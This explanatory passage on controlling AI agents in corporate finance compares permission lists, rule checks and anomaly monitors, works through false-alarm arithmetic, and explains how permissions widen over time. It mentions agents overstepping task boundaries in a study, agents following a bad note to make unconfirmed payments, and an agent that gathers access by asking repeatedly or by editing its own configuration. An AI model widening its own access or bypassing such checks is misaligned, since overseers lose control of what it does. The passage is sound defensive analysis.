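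Permissions work best when the task is narrow. An agent asked to sort out whatever is delaying the company's payments to suppliers might need to read contracts, staff emails and calendars, but the same permissions would let it search a manager's mailbox for no good reason. Cao and colleagues could tell overstepping from useful work because each task came with a list of forbidden actions, about six on average. A company can't write such a list for every request its staff might make.

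An organization could grant access for one task at a time, but this slows the work down. It could instead have a language model judge whether each action fits the request, as auto mode does, but this brings back the errors of a detector. Many of the boundaries in Cao and colleagues' tasks were unwritten professional norms, which are hard to turn into rules that software can check.

Broad permissions also make it unclear what the agent is for. Schnurr warns that a general-purpose agent connected to a company's systems could start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, although nobody deployed it for that purpose. The AI Act's rules on changing a system's purpose don't suit this case well, because they assume somebody made the change.

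### Violations and false alarms

A rule needs no deviation score or learning period, so it works from an agent's first day. The agent can't weaken the rule by changing slowly. The rule also works for an agent with no peers. If all 20 invoice agents follow the same bad note and try to pay an unconfirmed account, the software will hold all 20 payments.

But rules still produce false alarms, and harmful sessions are rare. Suppose 1% of the company's payments each month are to accounts that no clerk has confirmed yet, mostly because suppliers are new or have changed banks. The software would hold 2,000 payments. Even if both of the month's harmful sessions were among them, precision would be 0.1%, worse than the anomaly monitor's 1%.

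These alarms are easier to deal with because the reviewer knows which rule the payment broke and what would resolve it. At five minutes per phone call, the 2,000 checks would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. In return, the company would catch bank-change frauds that the baseline accepts. The number of alarms also wouldn't rise just because the agents had learned to work differently.

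Other false alarms come from mistakes and gaps in the specification. The yearly audit needs seven years of invoices, but the specification lets agents open only two years of records, so it blocks the audit. Two suppliers may merge, or someone may leave a zero off a payment limit. In each case the agent is doing what the company wants, and a person has to correct the rule.

### How permissions widen

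The quickest way to stop a false alarm is to loosen the rule that caused it. Suppose the finance director gets tired of approving payments just above the limit and raises it by 10% every month. Each increase looks modest, but after a year a $10,000 limit has grown to about $31,400. A signed change record would show who approved each increase, but perhaps nobody ever decided that agents should be able to pay $31,400 on their own.

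Staff can widen an agent's reach without giving it new permissions. In another of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings to lower the score job applicants need to be shortlisted. The code and the training data stay the same, but the system's risks may have changed.

An agent can contribute to this even if it has no plan to gain power. If it learns that asking for access gets a task finished, it will tend to ask more often, and a busy operator may approve almost every request, as Claude Code's users did with its permission prompts. An agent that can edit its own configuration files wouldn't need to ask. The company should therefore store the specification where the agents can't write to it.

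Expiry dates limit the build-up of exceptions. If the security team grants five exceptions a month and none expires, 60 will be in force after a year. If each lasts 30 days, about five will be in force at any time. The auditors could get access to seven years of invoices for a week, after which the two-year rule would apply again.

The team should also compare the current specification with the first approved version, for example every quarter, and ask someone who doesn't handle the daily alarms to justify the differences. It could remove permissions that the agents haven't used for 90 days, though it would have to restore a few for rare jobs. These steps won't help much if renewals become automatic, because the 60 exceptions will then stay in force.
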